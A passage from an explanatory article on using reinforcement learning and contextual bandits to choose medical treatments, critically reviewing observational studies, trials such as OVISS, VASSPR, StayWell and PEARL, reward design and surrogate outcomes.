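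The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose (median 0.20, compared with 0.37). The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care resembled the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If that were a causal effect, it would cut a mortality of 40% to about 35%, a remarkable gain from changing when to start an old drug.

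Since no patient had received care from the model, Kalimouttou and colleagues relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives each patient a weight equal to the product, over all steps, of

chance that the new policy takes the recorded action ÷ chance that the doctor takes it

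The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' rewards. For a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, the numerator of the fraction is 1 when the doctor agreed and 0 when the doctor didn't, so a single disagreement removes the patient from the average.

Very few patients match a policy throughout a long treatment. If doctors agree with the policy on 90% of hourly decisions, independently each time, only 8% of patients still match it after 24 hours. The weights of these remaining patients can also be very uneven. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, together they provide about as much information as four equally weighted patients. OVISS had an easier task because its model covered only when to start one drug. Even so, the two percentages imply that at least 56% of the patients went without vasopressin when the rule called for it.

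The weights also depend on estimates of how likely each doctor was to act, so unrecorded severity affects the evaluation as well as the training. Because both can miss the same information, the evaluation can appear to confirm a policy when it only repeats the policy's error. Perera and colleagues similarly question whether retrospective gains reflect better decisions or an elaborate imitation of flawed records.

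Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, list what OVISS left out, including antibiotics, culture results, other vasopressors and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. They also note that its 14 hourly variables described the patient's current state but not trends or earlier treatment. The model could therefore receive the same inputs for two patients with the same blood pressure, one recovering and one collapsing, even though a nurse could tell them apart.

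It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Doctors tend to save vasopressin for the sickest patients, which should make the rule look worse than it is. But they may also withhold it from patients they expect to die, and hospitals that start it early may be quicker with antibiotics as well. Either would make the rule look better than it is.

To measure how fragile the finding was, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, the smallest association that an unrecorded confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away entirely. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

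E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 gives 1.23. Because death was common in these patients, the usual approximation takes the square root, giving a risk ratio of 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46, which matches the figure Murray and colleagues quote. A confounder that raised both the chance of care resembling the rule and the chance of survival by 46% would be enough to explain away the association. For the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, the E-value is about 1.27. Prompt, effective antibiotics could plausibly reach either threshold.

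The study also planned a negative control, which would test whether following the rule predicted death in odd rather than even time blocks. This is a weak check on confounding. Severe illness raises the risk of death equally in odd and even blocks, so even a heavily confounded analysis should pass.

Murray and colleagues also rightly question the comparisons in OVISS. It tested its rule against simple ones, such as starting vasopressin above a norepinephrine dose of 0.7, which is later than current guidelines suggest. A threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer comparison. If that simple rule did equally well, hospitals wouldn't need reinforcement learning.

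The trade press was less cautious. CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, made a causal claim, though Natalie Achamallah, the specialist interviewed for the article, said OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### What a randomised trial found

The VASSPR trial has since tested the timing of vasopressin directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switched, in randomised order, between two recommendations. One was to add vasopressin once other drugs reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other was to wait until 0.4.

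The trial covered 3,959 adults. According to Europa Press's *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026), survival over 28 days and time out of hospital were similar whether the drug was started early or later. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common when the drug was started early.

VASSPR didn't directly test the OVISS rule, which tailors the start to each patient and could in principle beat any fixed threshold. Doctors in VASSPR could also ignore the recommendation, which would shrink the difference between the groups. But the trial's two thresholds were further apart than the median doses at which the OVISS rule and the doctors started, and a trial of this size would probably have detected a five-point drop in mortality. Much of the benefit in OVISS most likely came from differences between patients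 or hospitals.

Other evidence on septic shock supports this. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs that found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reviews whether to start drugs that raise blood pressure before patients have had all their fluids. Two large randomised trials found no survival benefit from starting early. The observational studies contradicted each other, which the review attributes mainly to confounding by severity and inconsistent definitions.

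The outcome discussed so far is death, which is much easier to record than pain. Intensive-care records also contain hourly measurements of how ill each patient is. A system that learned pain treatments from ordinary clinic records would have far less data with which to adjust for confounding.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A model can harm patients even if it only predicts outcomes and leaves the decision to a doctor. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) explains why with the example of a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to people near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predictions, who have slow-growing tumours.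 But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the people it would have helped.

Suppose, for example, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but 20% without it. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model correctly learned survival rates of 40% and 60%. After the new policy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%.

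The model's AUC then rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because the policy has made outcomes even worse for patients with poor predictions. A hospital that monitored only AUC would see the change as a success.

Calibration, a different measure, would reveal the change in this case. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted survival of 40%, about 40% survive. Here only 20% do. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that calibration can't serve as a goal either. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it either changed no treatments or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration. AUC also falls when doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, because fewer of those patients have the predicted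 heart attack. An administrator may then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

The proofs assume two kinds of patient and an old policy that treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the exact rules for interpreting a change in AUC may not carry over. Even without those assumptions, the central point holds that accuracy measures how well a model predicts outcomes, while patients care whether decisions based on the model improve those outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing this in a trial that gives the model to only some caregivers, chosen at random.

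The same problem can arise with patient-reported outcomes. If surgeons turn away patients because a tool predicts they are unlikely to improve after knee replacement, some of those patients will have had little chance of improving without surgery. They will stay in pain, and the prediction will seem to have been right.

### What copying clinicians avoids

A model trained to reproduce doctors' prescriptions avoids these difficulties because it does not estimate treatment effects. In the pain example, such a model would learn to treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. The table compares that policy with policies learned from the patients' reports.

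| Policy | Average pain |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody, learned from the raw comparison | 50 |
| Copy the doctors | 45 |
| Treat everyone, learned after adjusting for severity | 40 |

The system that copies the doctors does better than the one trained on outcomes without adjusting for confounding. Adjusting only for the X-ray grade wouldn't help, because treatment would still look harmful and the system would still treat nobody. But the system that copies the doctors can't learn that they undertreat mild cases, however much data it gets.

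Doctors also form their views from confounded experience. If patients get an injection on a bad day and later feel better, their doctor may conclude that the injection worked when the improvement was only regression to the mean. A model trained to copy doctors will reproduce that belief. Clinicians can avoid some of these mistakes because they also learn from randomised trials. A system that learns from patients' reports needs randomised evidence too, either from existing trials or from randomising some of its own choices.

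If the records include patients' own pain reports from before the treatment decision, and doctors treated similar patients differently, a model trained on outcomes has a fair chance of improving on current practice. Without those earlier reports, training the model to copy the doctors is usually safer.

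## Learning from patients' reports during treatment

A system can get randomised evidence from its own patients. It tries a treatment, asks patients how they are, and uses their answers to choose later treatments. Researchers have tested such systems on people who have chronic pain or low mood, or who exercise too little, and one system saved therapists a lot of time. But only two of the trials compared the learned choices with random ones, and neither found a clear benefit on its main outcome.

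### Choosing partly at random

Most of these systems are contextual bandits, like the exercise app that lost its unhappy users. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to find out which one pays best while spending money on the others. In a medical version, one round goes like this:

1. The system records the patient's state, such as last week's pain and the number of sessions so far.
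2. It uses earlier results to estimate the reward for each available action in that state.
3. It picks an action by lottery. The action with the highest estimate might get an 80% chance, with the others sharing the rest. The system stores the action and the chance it had.
4. The patient reports how they are, and a formula turns the report into a reward.
5. The system adds the new result to its data and updates its estimates.

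Without random assignment, a good treatment might never be tried again if its first two patients happened to have a bad week. Random assignment also removes confounding by indication.

This time, a system instead of a doctor chooses which of the 2,000 pain patients from the last section to treat. Their records include an X-ray grade but not the severity of their condition. The system randomly treats 80% of patients with a high grade and 20% of those with a low grade.

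| | High grade | Low grade |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 patients, average pain 48 | 200 patients, average pain 32 |
| Untreated | 200 patients, average pain 58 | 800 patients, average pain 42 |

Treated patients report 10 points less pain in both columns, which is the true effect. When doctors chose who was treated, the same comparison made the treatment appear to increase pain by 11.4 points, because doctors had acted on unrecorded complaints. Here the design ensures that the chance of treatment depends only on the grade, whereas researchers could never check whether old records included everything that influenced doctors' choices.

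The system still has to use the chances it stored when it compares treated and untreated patients. More of the treated patients have a high grade, so a raw comparison gives average pain scores of 44.8 with treatment and 45.2 without, as if the treatment did almost nothing. Using the stored chances to weight the patients gives the correct averages of 40 and 50. Researchers working with old records have to estimate these chances, but here the system recorded them.

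Randomisation prevents bias only in the choice of action, so the rewards are still biased if patients who feel worse stop replying. Researchers should count patients under the session they were assigned even if they don't pick up the phone, because those who pick up may differ from those who don't.

The stored probabilities also have to match what the software did. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in two trials of learning apps. On the first day of one trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm kept them on its list, and a participant got the option meant for someone else. Both teams checked that the probability of each action stayed within set limits, and both had a fallback that sent a prompt with 50% probability if the normal process failed.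 The fallback isn't personalised, but researchers can still use the data because they know the probability.

### Therapy sessions for chronic pain

Cognitive behavioural therapy helps people with chronic pain change habits and thoughts that make the pain more disabling. A standard course takes about ten long sessions, and there aren't enough therapists. John Piette's group at the University of Michigan built a system to find out which patients could manage with less therapist time. Each week, it chose one of three options for each patient: a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call, or a recorded message in which the therapist commented on the patient's progress.

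Piette, Krein and colleagues changed the reward between the plan and the trial. Their protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (2016), proposed basing the reward on step counts alone. Patients would key in their pedometer reading during a daily automated call. The group considered steps an objective measure of function and a direct target of the therapy. Patients' answers about pain would inform each decision but wouldn't count towards the reward, and the group planned to examine a combined reward only after the trial.

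*An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, 2023) confirms that the trial itself used a reward combining step counts with how much pain interfered with the patient's life. This was probably better than using step counts alone, because someone can walk further and feel worse. The step counts also depended on honest reporting. Each week's walking goal was 10% above the previous week's average, so a patient who wanted an easier goal had a reason to report fewer steps.

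The protocol specified a bandit algorithm called LinUCB. It estimates each action's reward with a linear equation, then adds a bonus for actions it knows little about:

score = estimated reward + α × uncertainty of the estimate

where α sets how strongly it favours uncertain options. The textbook version always takes the highest score, with no lottery, but Piette and colleagues planned to choose sessions with probabilities that shifted as results came in. The system pooled data from all its patients, so later patients could benefit from what it had learned from earlier ones. Experts could also restrict its choices, for instance by requiring two long sessions if a patient's activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row.

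The trial, published in 2022, had 278 participants with chronic back pain, mostly older men. Its main outcome was the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, a PROM scored from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning worse disability. The trial tested noninferiority, which means checking whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a margin set in advance. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News, the AI-guided group scored 0.72 points lower than the standard group after three months (95% confidence interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher). At the unfavourable end of that interval, the AI-guided patients would be only slightly more disabled than the standard group. After six months they scored 1.24 points lower, and 37% of them had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard group.

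The mix of sessions took only 30% as much therapist time as ten full calls, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022). That is about 135 minutes per patient instead of 450. The system had the data it needed for 94% of its decisions, so most patients were evidently willing to keep reporting.

The time saving is impressive, but the trial can't show that learning produced it. A clinic could save just as much time by giving everyone a few calls and a lot of recorded messages. The trial needed a third group that got the same three kinds of session, chosen at random, to test the learning. It also had no untreated group, so the result would look the same if neither programme did much. Earlier trials of CBT for pain make that less likely. But only 57% of the standard group completed all ten weeks, against 82% of the AI-guided group, so the system may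 have matched standard therapy partly because many patients in the standard group didn't finish it.

The group's next system, PowerED, learned from self-reports alone. Its 228 patients had come to emergency departments in pain and said they had recently misused opioid painkillers. For 12 weeks, the system chose between a short recorded call, a longer one and a 20-minute call from a counsellor. In automated calls, patients reported how often in the past day they had needed more pills than prescribed, taken someone else's, or used them for problems such as poor sleep. Their answers were used to calculate a weekly risk score from 1 (best) to 7, which the system was designed to lower. Patients who said they had taken no pills scored 1 and got other questions instead, so nobody could shorten the call by denying use.

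The share of counsellor calls fell from 34% in the first five weeks to 16% after 125 weeks. Among the patients at highest risk, the average score improved from 2.3 to 1.3 over roughly the same period. Piette concludes that the system learned which sessions worked best, but the evidence is weak. In 81% of the weeks with data, patients already had the best possible score. The system also used a recording when it predicted that a counsellor would get similar results, so it could have cut counselling without learning who benefits from it.

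The improvement in scores also comes from comparing patients who joined early with others who joined up to two and a half years later, during the pandemic. The analysis left out the trial's control group, which could have shown whether risk fell without the system. Patients answered only 51% of the calls, and Piette acknowledges that some probably understated their opioid use.

### Mood ratings by text message

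StayWell, a text-messaging programme for depression and anxiety, compared tips chosen by a learning algorithm with tips chosen at random. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) analyses results from 1,121 US adults, most of whom had answered adverts on social media. For 60 days, the adaptive group got daily tips chosen by the algorithm, the random group got random tips, and the control group got none. All three groups also got a daily text asking them to rate their current mood from 1 to 9.

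In the adaptive group, this mood rating was the reward. Every morning the algorithm updated a separate linear regression for each person, then picked one of six kinds of tip, or no tip, and one of three time windows. One kind suggested enjoyable activities, for example, and another dealt with sleep, diet and exercise. The regression used the day of the week, the person's average mood over the past week and the messages they had recently received.

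The main outcomes were two PROMs, the PHQ-8 for depression (0 to 24, higher is worse) and the GAD-7 for anxiety. The table shows the average PHQ-8 scores of those who completed the final survey and the share of mood questions each group answered.

| Group | PHQ-8 at start | PHQ-8 at end | Change | Mood questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tips | 11.52 | 8.38 | −3.14 | 74% |
| Random tips | 10.89 | 8.39 | −2.50 | 76% |
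| Mood question only | 10.91 | 8.25 | −2.66 | 81% |

The adaptive group improved most, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.234). All three groups finished with nearly the same score, so the adaptive group improved more because it started higher. Regression to the mean could account for some of that extra improvement. Anxiety showed a similar pattern (p = 0.053).

The trial could have missed a small benefit. With about 316 people per group and an SD of 4.9 points in the change scores, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 points. The observed difference between adaptive and random tips was smaller, at 0.64 points.

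Among people who started with a PHQ-8 score below 10, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues found that the algorithm's adaptive tips lowered depression scores by 1.2 points more than random tips did. But this was one of several analyses they ran after the main result was disappointing, and they don't report a significant advantage over sending no tips. They had also removed 97 people from the adaptive group because a coding error sent them the wrong messages, which may have made the groups less comparable.

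The poor result is most likely due to a shortage of data. Someone who answers 74% of 60 daily questions provides about 44 ratings. Seven choices of tip (counting "none") and three time windows make about 20 options, so the algorithm had about two ratings for each.

Suppose one person's mood varies from day to day with an SD of 1.5 points, and the best option raises it by 0.5. Detecting that difference takes about 140 ratings per option, by the formula for trial sizes in the section on noise. For 20 options that is 2,800 ratings, or nearly eight years of daily answers. A regression that assumes each tip works equally well at any time of day needs fewer, but seven kinds of tip would still require almost 1,000 ratings.

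With so little information, the algorithm seems to have chosen messages almost at random. In both the adaptive and random groups, people received an average of about eight messages of each type, and the most anyone received of one type was 18. If the algorithm had learned that sleep tips worked best for someone, it should have sent that person far more of them. It may still have personalised the timing or the order.

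Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest pooling everyone's data, as Piette's systems did. The adaptive group's nearly 17,000 ratings would have provided about 800 per option, enough to find out which tips work best on average. But a pooled model learns what suits people with similar records, so it can miss what is specific to one person.

Delayed reward was another problem, and more data wouldn't have fixed it. The mood question arrived three hours after the tip, but a tip about sleep can hardly work before bedtime. If it helped that night, the next day's tip would get the credit.

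Arévalo Avalos and colleagues' other explanation is that answering a daily question about mood is itself a treatment. People who track their mood may notice what affects it and act on that. In an earlier StayWell study, mood ratings rose during the first two or three weeks whatever messages people got. The explanation is plausible, but no group went without the question. People also probably respond to adverts about mental health when they feel worse than usual, so many would have improved anyway. Depression scores fell by 29% among people who started at 10 or above and by 8% among the rest. Regression to the mean would predict this, but a treatment that helps the sickest most would give the same pattern.

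If the daily question does help, it makes other trials harder to interpret. In Piette's pain trial, the AI-guided patients reported on themselves every day by automated call and the standard group didn't get those calls, so any benefit from daily reporting would have looked like a benefit of the system. For a fair comparison, both groups should get the same questions.

Frequent messages may also reduce the number of rewards available to learn from. The control group, which got the fewest texts, answered the most mood questions. Across all groups, people who got an automatic comment after every rating replied slightly less often (76%) than people who got one after a third of their ratings (80%).

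### Measured steps and completed exercises

Sensors can provide a reward every day without anyone answering a question. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) describe Google's PEARL trial, which used step counts from Fitbit devices. They randomised 13,463 users to four groups for 60 days. The control group got no extra messages. The random group got a randomly chosen message each day, and the fixed group got messages weighted towards the obstacles to exercise each person had named in a survey. In the fourth group, a contextual bandit chose among six message themes and two delivery times.

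The reward compared the person's steps in the 24 hours after a message with their own usual number:

reward = (steps − usual steps) ÷ usual steps

Someone who usually takes 5,600 steps and takes 6,160 after a message earns a reward of 0.10. Each week the system retrained on everyone's results, weighting them by the stored chance of each message. It followed its own recommendation on most days, probably 70 to 80% of them, and otherwise chose at random. (The published account of these percentages contradicts itself.)

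The table shows how many more daily steps the bandit group gained than each of the others.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Messages based on the survey | 238 | 135 |

In the first month the bandit group did better than all the others, by a margin that chance would not easily explain. This is the best evidence so far that such a system can learn something useful. But the main outcome was the change by month 2, and by then the group's advantages over random and survey-based messages had shrunk enough that chance could explain them. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the bandit group still beat the control group, but that was not one of the four comparisons they had chosen in advance, none of which was statistically significant.

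The analysis also covered only 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised. Others had withdrawn, worn the device too little or turned out not to meet the entry criteria. Withdrawal was most common in the control group, so motivation may differ between the groups analysed.

PEARL had far more data than StayWell. The roughly 2,000 people analysed in its bandit group could supply up to 120,000 daily rewards, or about 10,000 per option. Yet the bandit's advantage over random messages in month 2 was under 3% of the usual step count, so a lack of data can't fully explain weak results. If one encouraging text works about as well as another, even a perfect algorithm gains little by choosing between them. Learning should help more when the options have very different effects on different patients, as with surgery and physiotherapy, but those choices come up rarely and are harder to randomise.

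Step counts also measure only part of health. If a message shamed someone with a bad knee into walking further, PEARL's bandit would have counted that as a success, even if the walk left them in pain that evening.

A Chinese team had a different reason for not using symptoms as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that adjusts pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The team rewarded the app when men did their exercises and kept using it, and penalised it for abrupt or unsafe changes to the plan. The men record every leak in a diary, so the team could have rewarded the app for fewer leaks, but they argued that symptoms respond too slowly, and too differently from one man to the next, to guide short-term decisions.

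That caution is reasonable in a first test, because a system rewarded for quickly reducing leaks might push a man too hard or tell him to drink less. But an app rewarded for completed exercises can also succeed by prescribing easy ones. The team also describes the reward inconsistently. In one of their examples, the penalties shrink when leaks become less frequent, which would mean that symptoms do affect the reward.

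The pilot can't show which reward is better. Over three months, the median number of daily leaks among its 16 participants fell from seven to four, and their symptom scores improved. But there was no control group, and 11 of the men were within three months of surgery, when many would have been recovering anyway. Fan and colleagues present the results as exploratory.

### Language models

There seems to be no published example of a language model trained on changes in patients' symptoms. A therapy chatbot could in principle get a reward whenever a user's score fell on PHQ-9, a close relative of PHQ-8. The documented training methods for medical chatbots use physicians' rubrics and preferences, or ratings from users, which don't measure changes in symptoms.

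StayWell had too few patient reports to learn which of its roughly 20 options worked best. The problem is much worse for a chatbot, which can write an almost unlimited number of replies. A user might exchange 200 messages with it over six weeks and then provide one new depression score, which would not show which replies helped.

Even comparing two finished versions of a chatbot requires many participants. If changes in depression scores have an SD of 4.9 points, as they did in StayWell, detecting a 1-point difference between the versions takes about 375 people per version, all of whom have to complete the final questionnaire.

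It is more practical to have a language model write the options and a bandit choose between them. PEARL came close to this. Behavioural scientists wrote about 20 messages for each theme, language models added another 5 to 10, and the experts checked them before the bandit could use the theme. The step counts changed which themes people got but didn't change the language models. A therapy service could do the same with three or four versions of a chatbot, assigning them partly at random and using later symptom scores as the reward. The versions would have to differ a lot. If they differed as little as StayWell's tips did, the service would need thousands of patients to find the best one.

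## Outcomes that arrive late

StayWell's algorithm got its reward three hours after each tip, but a knee replacement takes about a year to judge. By then a lot else has happened to the patient, and the hospital may have changed the operation or the software that recommended it.

### A year's wait for a knee score

Suppose a hospital does ten knee operations a week. Half the patients, chosen at random, get a total replacement, and the other half get a partial one, which replaces only the worn side of the joint. A year later they fill in the Oxford Knee Score, a PROM that runs from 0 to 48, where higher is better. One-year scores have an SD of about 9.6 points, so the hospital needs 58 patients per group to detect a 5-point difference, using the formula for trial sizes in the section on noise.

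The trial has enough patients after 12 weeks, but the last of them won't report their outcomes until week 64. By then, surgeons will have operated on more than 500 other people and given half of them the worse operation. Delay does the most harm when one treatment is clearly better. If the true difference is only 1 point, recruiting takes over five years, and one more year hardly matters.

During the year, some patients will fall, lose weight or have their other knee replaced. Random assignment stops these events from favouring either operation on average, but they still add noise. The hospital may also switch to a new implant, and the results would then be for an operation it no longer does. Software changes faster, and a chatbot updated every three months will be on its fifth version when the one-year outcomes from the first arrive.

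Official timetables are even slower. For Medicare's joint-replacement measure, patients report their outcomes 300 to 425 days after surgery. According to American Data Network's *CMS THA/TKA PRO-PM*, hospitals have until 30 September 2026 to submit data on operations dating back to July 2024. The penalty for submitting too little data starts in 2028, according to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

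Asking patients sooner shortens the wait for outcomes, but some patients' scores still change considerably afterwards. England's PROMs programme compares hospitals on six-month scores, and Browne, Bastaki and Dawson (2013), in *What is the optimal time point to assess patient-reported recovery*, asked whether that is too early. Clement, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *One-year Oxford knee scores should be used in preference to 6-month scores*, followed 1,574 total knee replacements. The average score rose by 1.1 points between six months and a year, but 24% of patients gained at least 5 points and 13% lost at least 5.

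Some of those changes are noise. If every patient had really gained 1.1 points, about one in six would still appear to gain 5, even with a reliability of 0.9. Six months therefore seems late enough to compare averages after the same operation, though a year is safer for judging one patient.

Comparing different operations is harder, because patients may recover from them at different speeds. *The one-year trajectories of patient-reported outcomes* (Christensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) matched 242 Danish patients who had partial knee replacements with 376 who had total ones. The table shows their median Oxford Knee Scores.

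| Months after surgery | Partial | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 6 | 39 | 35 | 4 |
| 12 | 39 | 38 | 1 |

Surgeons chose the operation, so confounding could explain some of the early gap. But Christensen and colleagues cite a randomised trial with the same pattern, a 6.2-point advantage for partial replacement after two months and none after two years.

A system rewarded at three months would learn a strong preference for partial replacements, and one rewarded at a year would learn almost none. Neither is quite right, because months of easier walking are worth something even if the other patients catch up. Christensen and colleagues accounted for those months by measuring the area under each patient's recovery curve, which was 19% smaller after a total replacement. That area would be a sensible reward, but it would still miss repeat operations, which are more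 common after partial replacement and can come years later.

### One result for many decisions

A knee score follows one main decision, but in intensive care, doctors adjust treatment repeatedly before the patient recovers or dies. Working out which of those decisions contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

Researchers can learn from survival whether a whole treatment policy works with far fewer patients than they need to learn which of its decisions mattered. Suppose 20% of patients die, and choosing the better dose in any one hour lowers mortality by 0.1 percentage points. A trial would need about 2.5 million patients per option to detect the effect of a single hour's choice. If a policy picks the better dose in all of 72 hours and the effects add up, mortality falls by 7.2 points, which a trial could detect with fewer than 500 patients per group.

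Offline reinforcement learning handles late outcomes by working backwards from the end of a stay and crediting earlier actions that tend to lead to better states. It can therefore combine information from patients whose stays only partly overlap. But errors in the estimates for later states spread to those for earlier states, adding to any error from confounding.

### Rewarding survival or rewarding each step

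Developers can avoid some of the difficulty of late outcomes by rewarding every step. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on the records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis.

The simplest reward gave +100 if the patient left intensive care alive and −100 if they died there. A second kind scored each step. For sepsis it used changes in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which adds up how badly a patient's organs are failing, and for dialysis it used an estimate of kidney function. A third kind mixed step rewards with survival. The group's own method, medR, has a language model choose important measurements and write a formula that turns them into a health score. Its reward is

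γ × next health score − current health score − cost of treatment

where the cost rises with the dose. The table shows the estimated value of each resulting policy, with higher (less negative) numbers better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' own care) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival or death | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Each step | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
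| Mixture | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The policy rewarded only for survival did worst among the trained policies for sepsis and ventilation. The medR policy did best, though for sepsis its lead over the policy trained with the ordinary step reward could be due to chance. For dialysis, the margins of error are too wide to rank the rewards.

Xu and colleagues scored all the policies with a reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so these values don't measure deaths prevented. That function probably also scores hourly measurements, which would give policies trained on those measurements an unfair advantage. A policy that saved more lives could still score badly. The paper's claim that medR beat clinicians by 77% on sepsis means even less, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would change the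 percentage without changing any patient's treatment.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often each sepsis policy agreed with the doctors of patients who survived. Agreement ranged only from 25.4% for the survival reward to 27.7% for medR among the four trained policies in the table. Agreement with doctors also can't show that a policy improves on them.

medR addresses a weakness of step rewards. A system that earns one point for every hour a patient's health score stays above 0.5 can earn more by keeping a stable patient in intensive care than by getting them out. With medR, if γ is 1 and treatment carries no penalty, the rewards add up to the final health score minus the first one. The system earns 0.2 when a patient improves from 0.4 to 0.6, however long they stay at 0.6 afterwards.

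medR further discourages long stays by making the health score fade with time, so that it halves every 48 hours in one published example. Because medR has no separate penalty for dying, a death can then produce a higher reward than a long stay. A patient who stays at 0.4 for 72 hours ends with a faded score of 0.14, for a total reward of −0.26. A patient who starts at 0.4 and dies after ten hours, with a last recorded score of 0.2, ends with a faded score of 0.17, for a total of −0.23. Xu and colleagues select formulas whose rewards correlate with survival, but a correlation in old records doesn't guarantee that a new policy will avoid such cases.

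Their survival reward ignores deaths after discharge from intensive care, on the grounds that a system shouldn't be penalized for what happens once it has stopped treating the patient. That makes credit assignment easier, but a policy that discharged frail patients too early would still earn its 100 points even if they died soon afterwards.

### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

A health score that replaces survival is a surrogate outcome. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition under which a surrogate is enough:

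P(late outcome | surrogate, traits, treatment) = P(late outcome | surrogate, traits)

Once researchers know the surrogate and the patient's traits before treatment, knowing which treatment the patient had does not help them predict the late outcome. Roughly, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the surrogate.

A single early measure rarely meets this condition. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Applied to knees, their method works like this:

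1. Take old records with early measures, such as pain and walking at three months, and one-year outcomes. Fit a model that predicts the one-year outcome from the early measures and the patient's traits. The records needn't include the treatment.
2. Run a new trial and collect the same traits and early measures.
3. Use the model to predict each new patient's one-year outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
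4. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

Suppose that in a linear model, each extra point on the three-month pain score adds 0.4 points to the predicted one-year score, and each extra point on the walking score adds 0.3. A treatment that raises the three-month pain score by 5 points and the walking score by 10 then has an estimated one-year effect of 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 points.

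Besides Prentice's condition, the method requires that the new trial be free of confounding, which random assignment ensures. It also requires comparability, meaning that the early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the old data and the new trial. A better rehabilitation programme could violate comparability by helping patients who recover slowly at first to catch up. Researchers can't test Prentice's condition or comparability with the two datasets, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

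In the Danish knee scores, partial replacement had a 5-point advantage at three months, but the medians differed by only 1 point at a year. If old records linked each extra point at three months to 0.6 points at a year, the early scores would have predicted a 3-point advantage. Prentice's condition fails here because two patients with the same three-month score have different prospects if one had a total replacement and is still recovering.

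Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. Training in Riverside had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Without using this result, they fitted the index on people in three other places and estimated the nine-year effect from Riverside's early data.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
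|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The index came close after a year and a half, whereas averaging the early effects gave nearly twice the true figure. But getting a close estimate depends on knowing how long to collect data. After two quarters the index gave 3.3 points, which was wrong despite a standard error of only 0.3. Without assuming Prentice's condition, the six-quarter data would have been consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have already matched long-term results.

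Researchers can also use the index to train a policy. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers at a business wanted to maximise revenue over 18 months. Policies trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not perform detectably better than existing practice. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. A hospital could similarly reward a system with predicted one-year scores, then replace the predictions with real scores as they arrive.

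### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong thing

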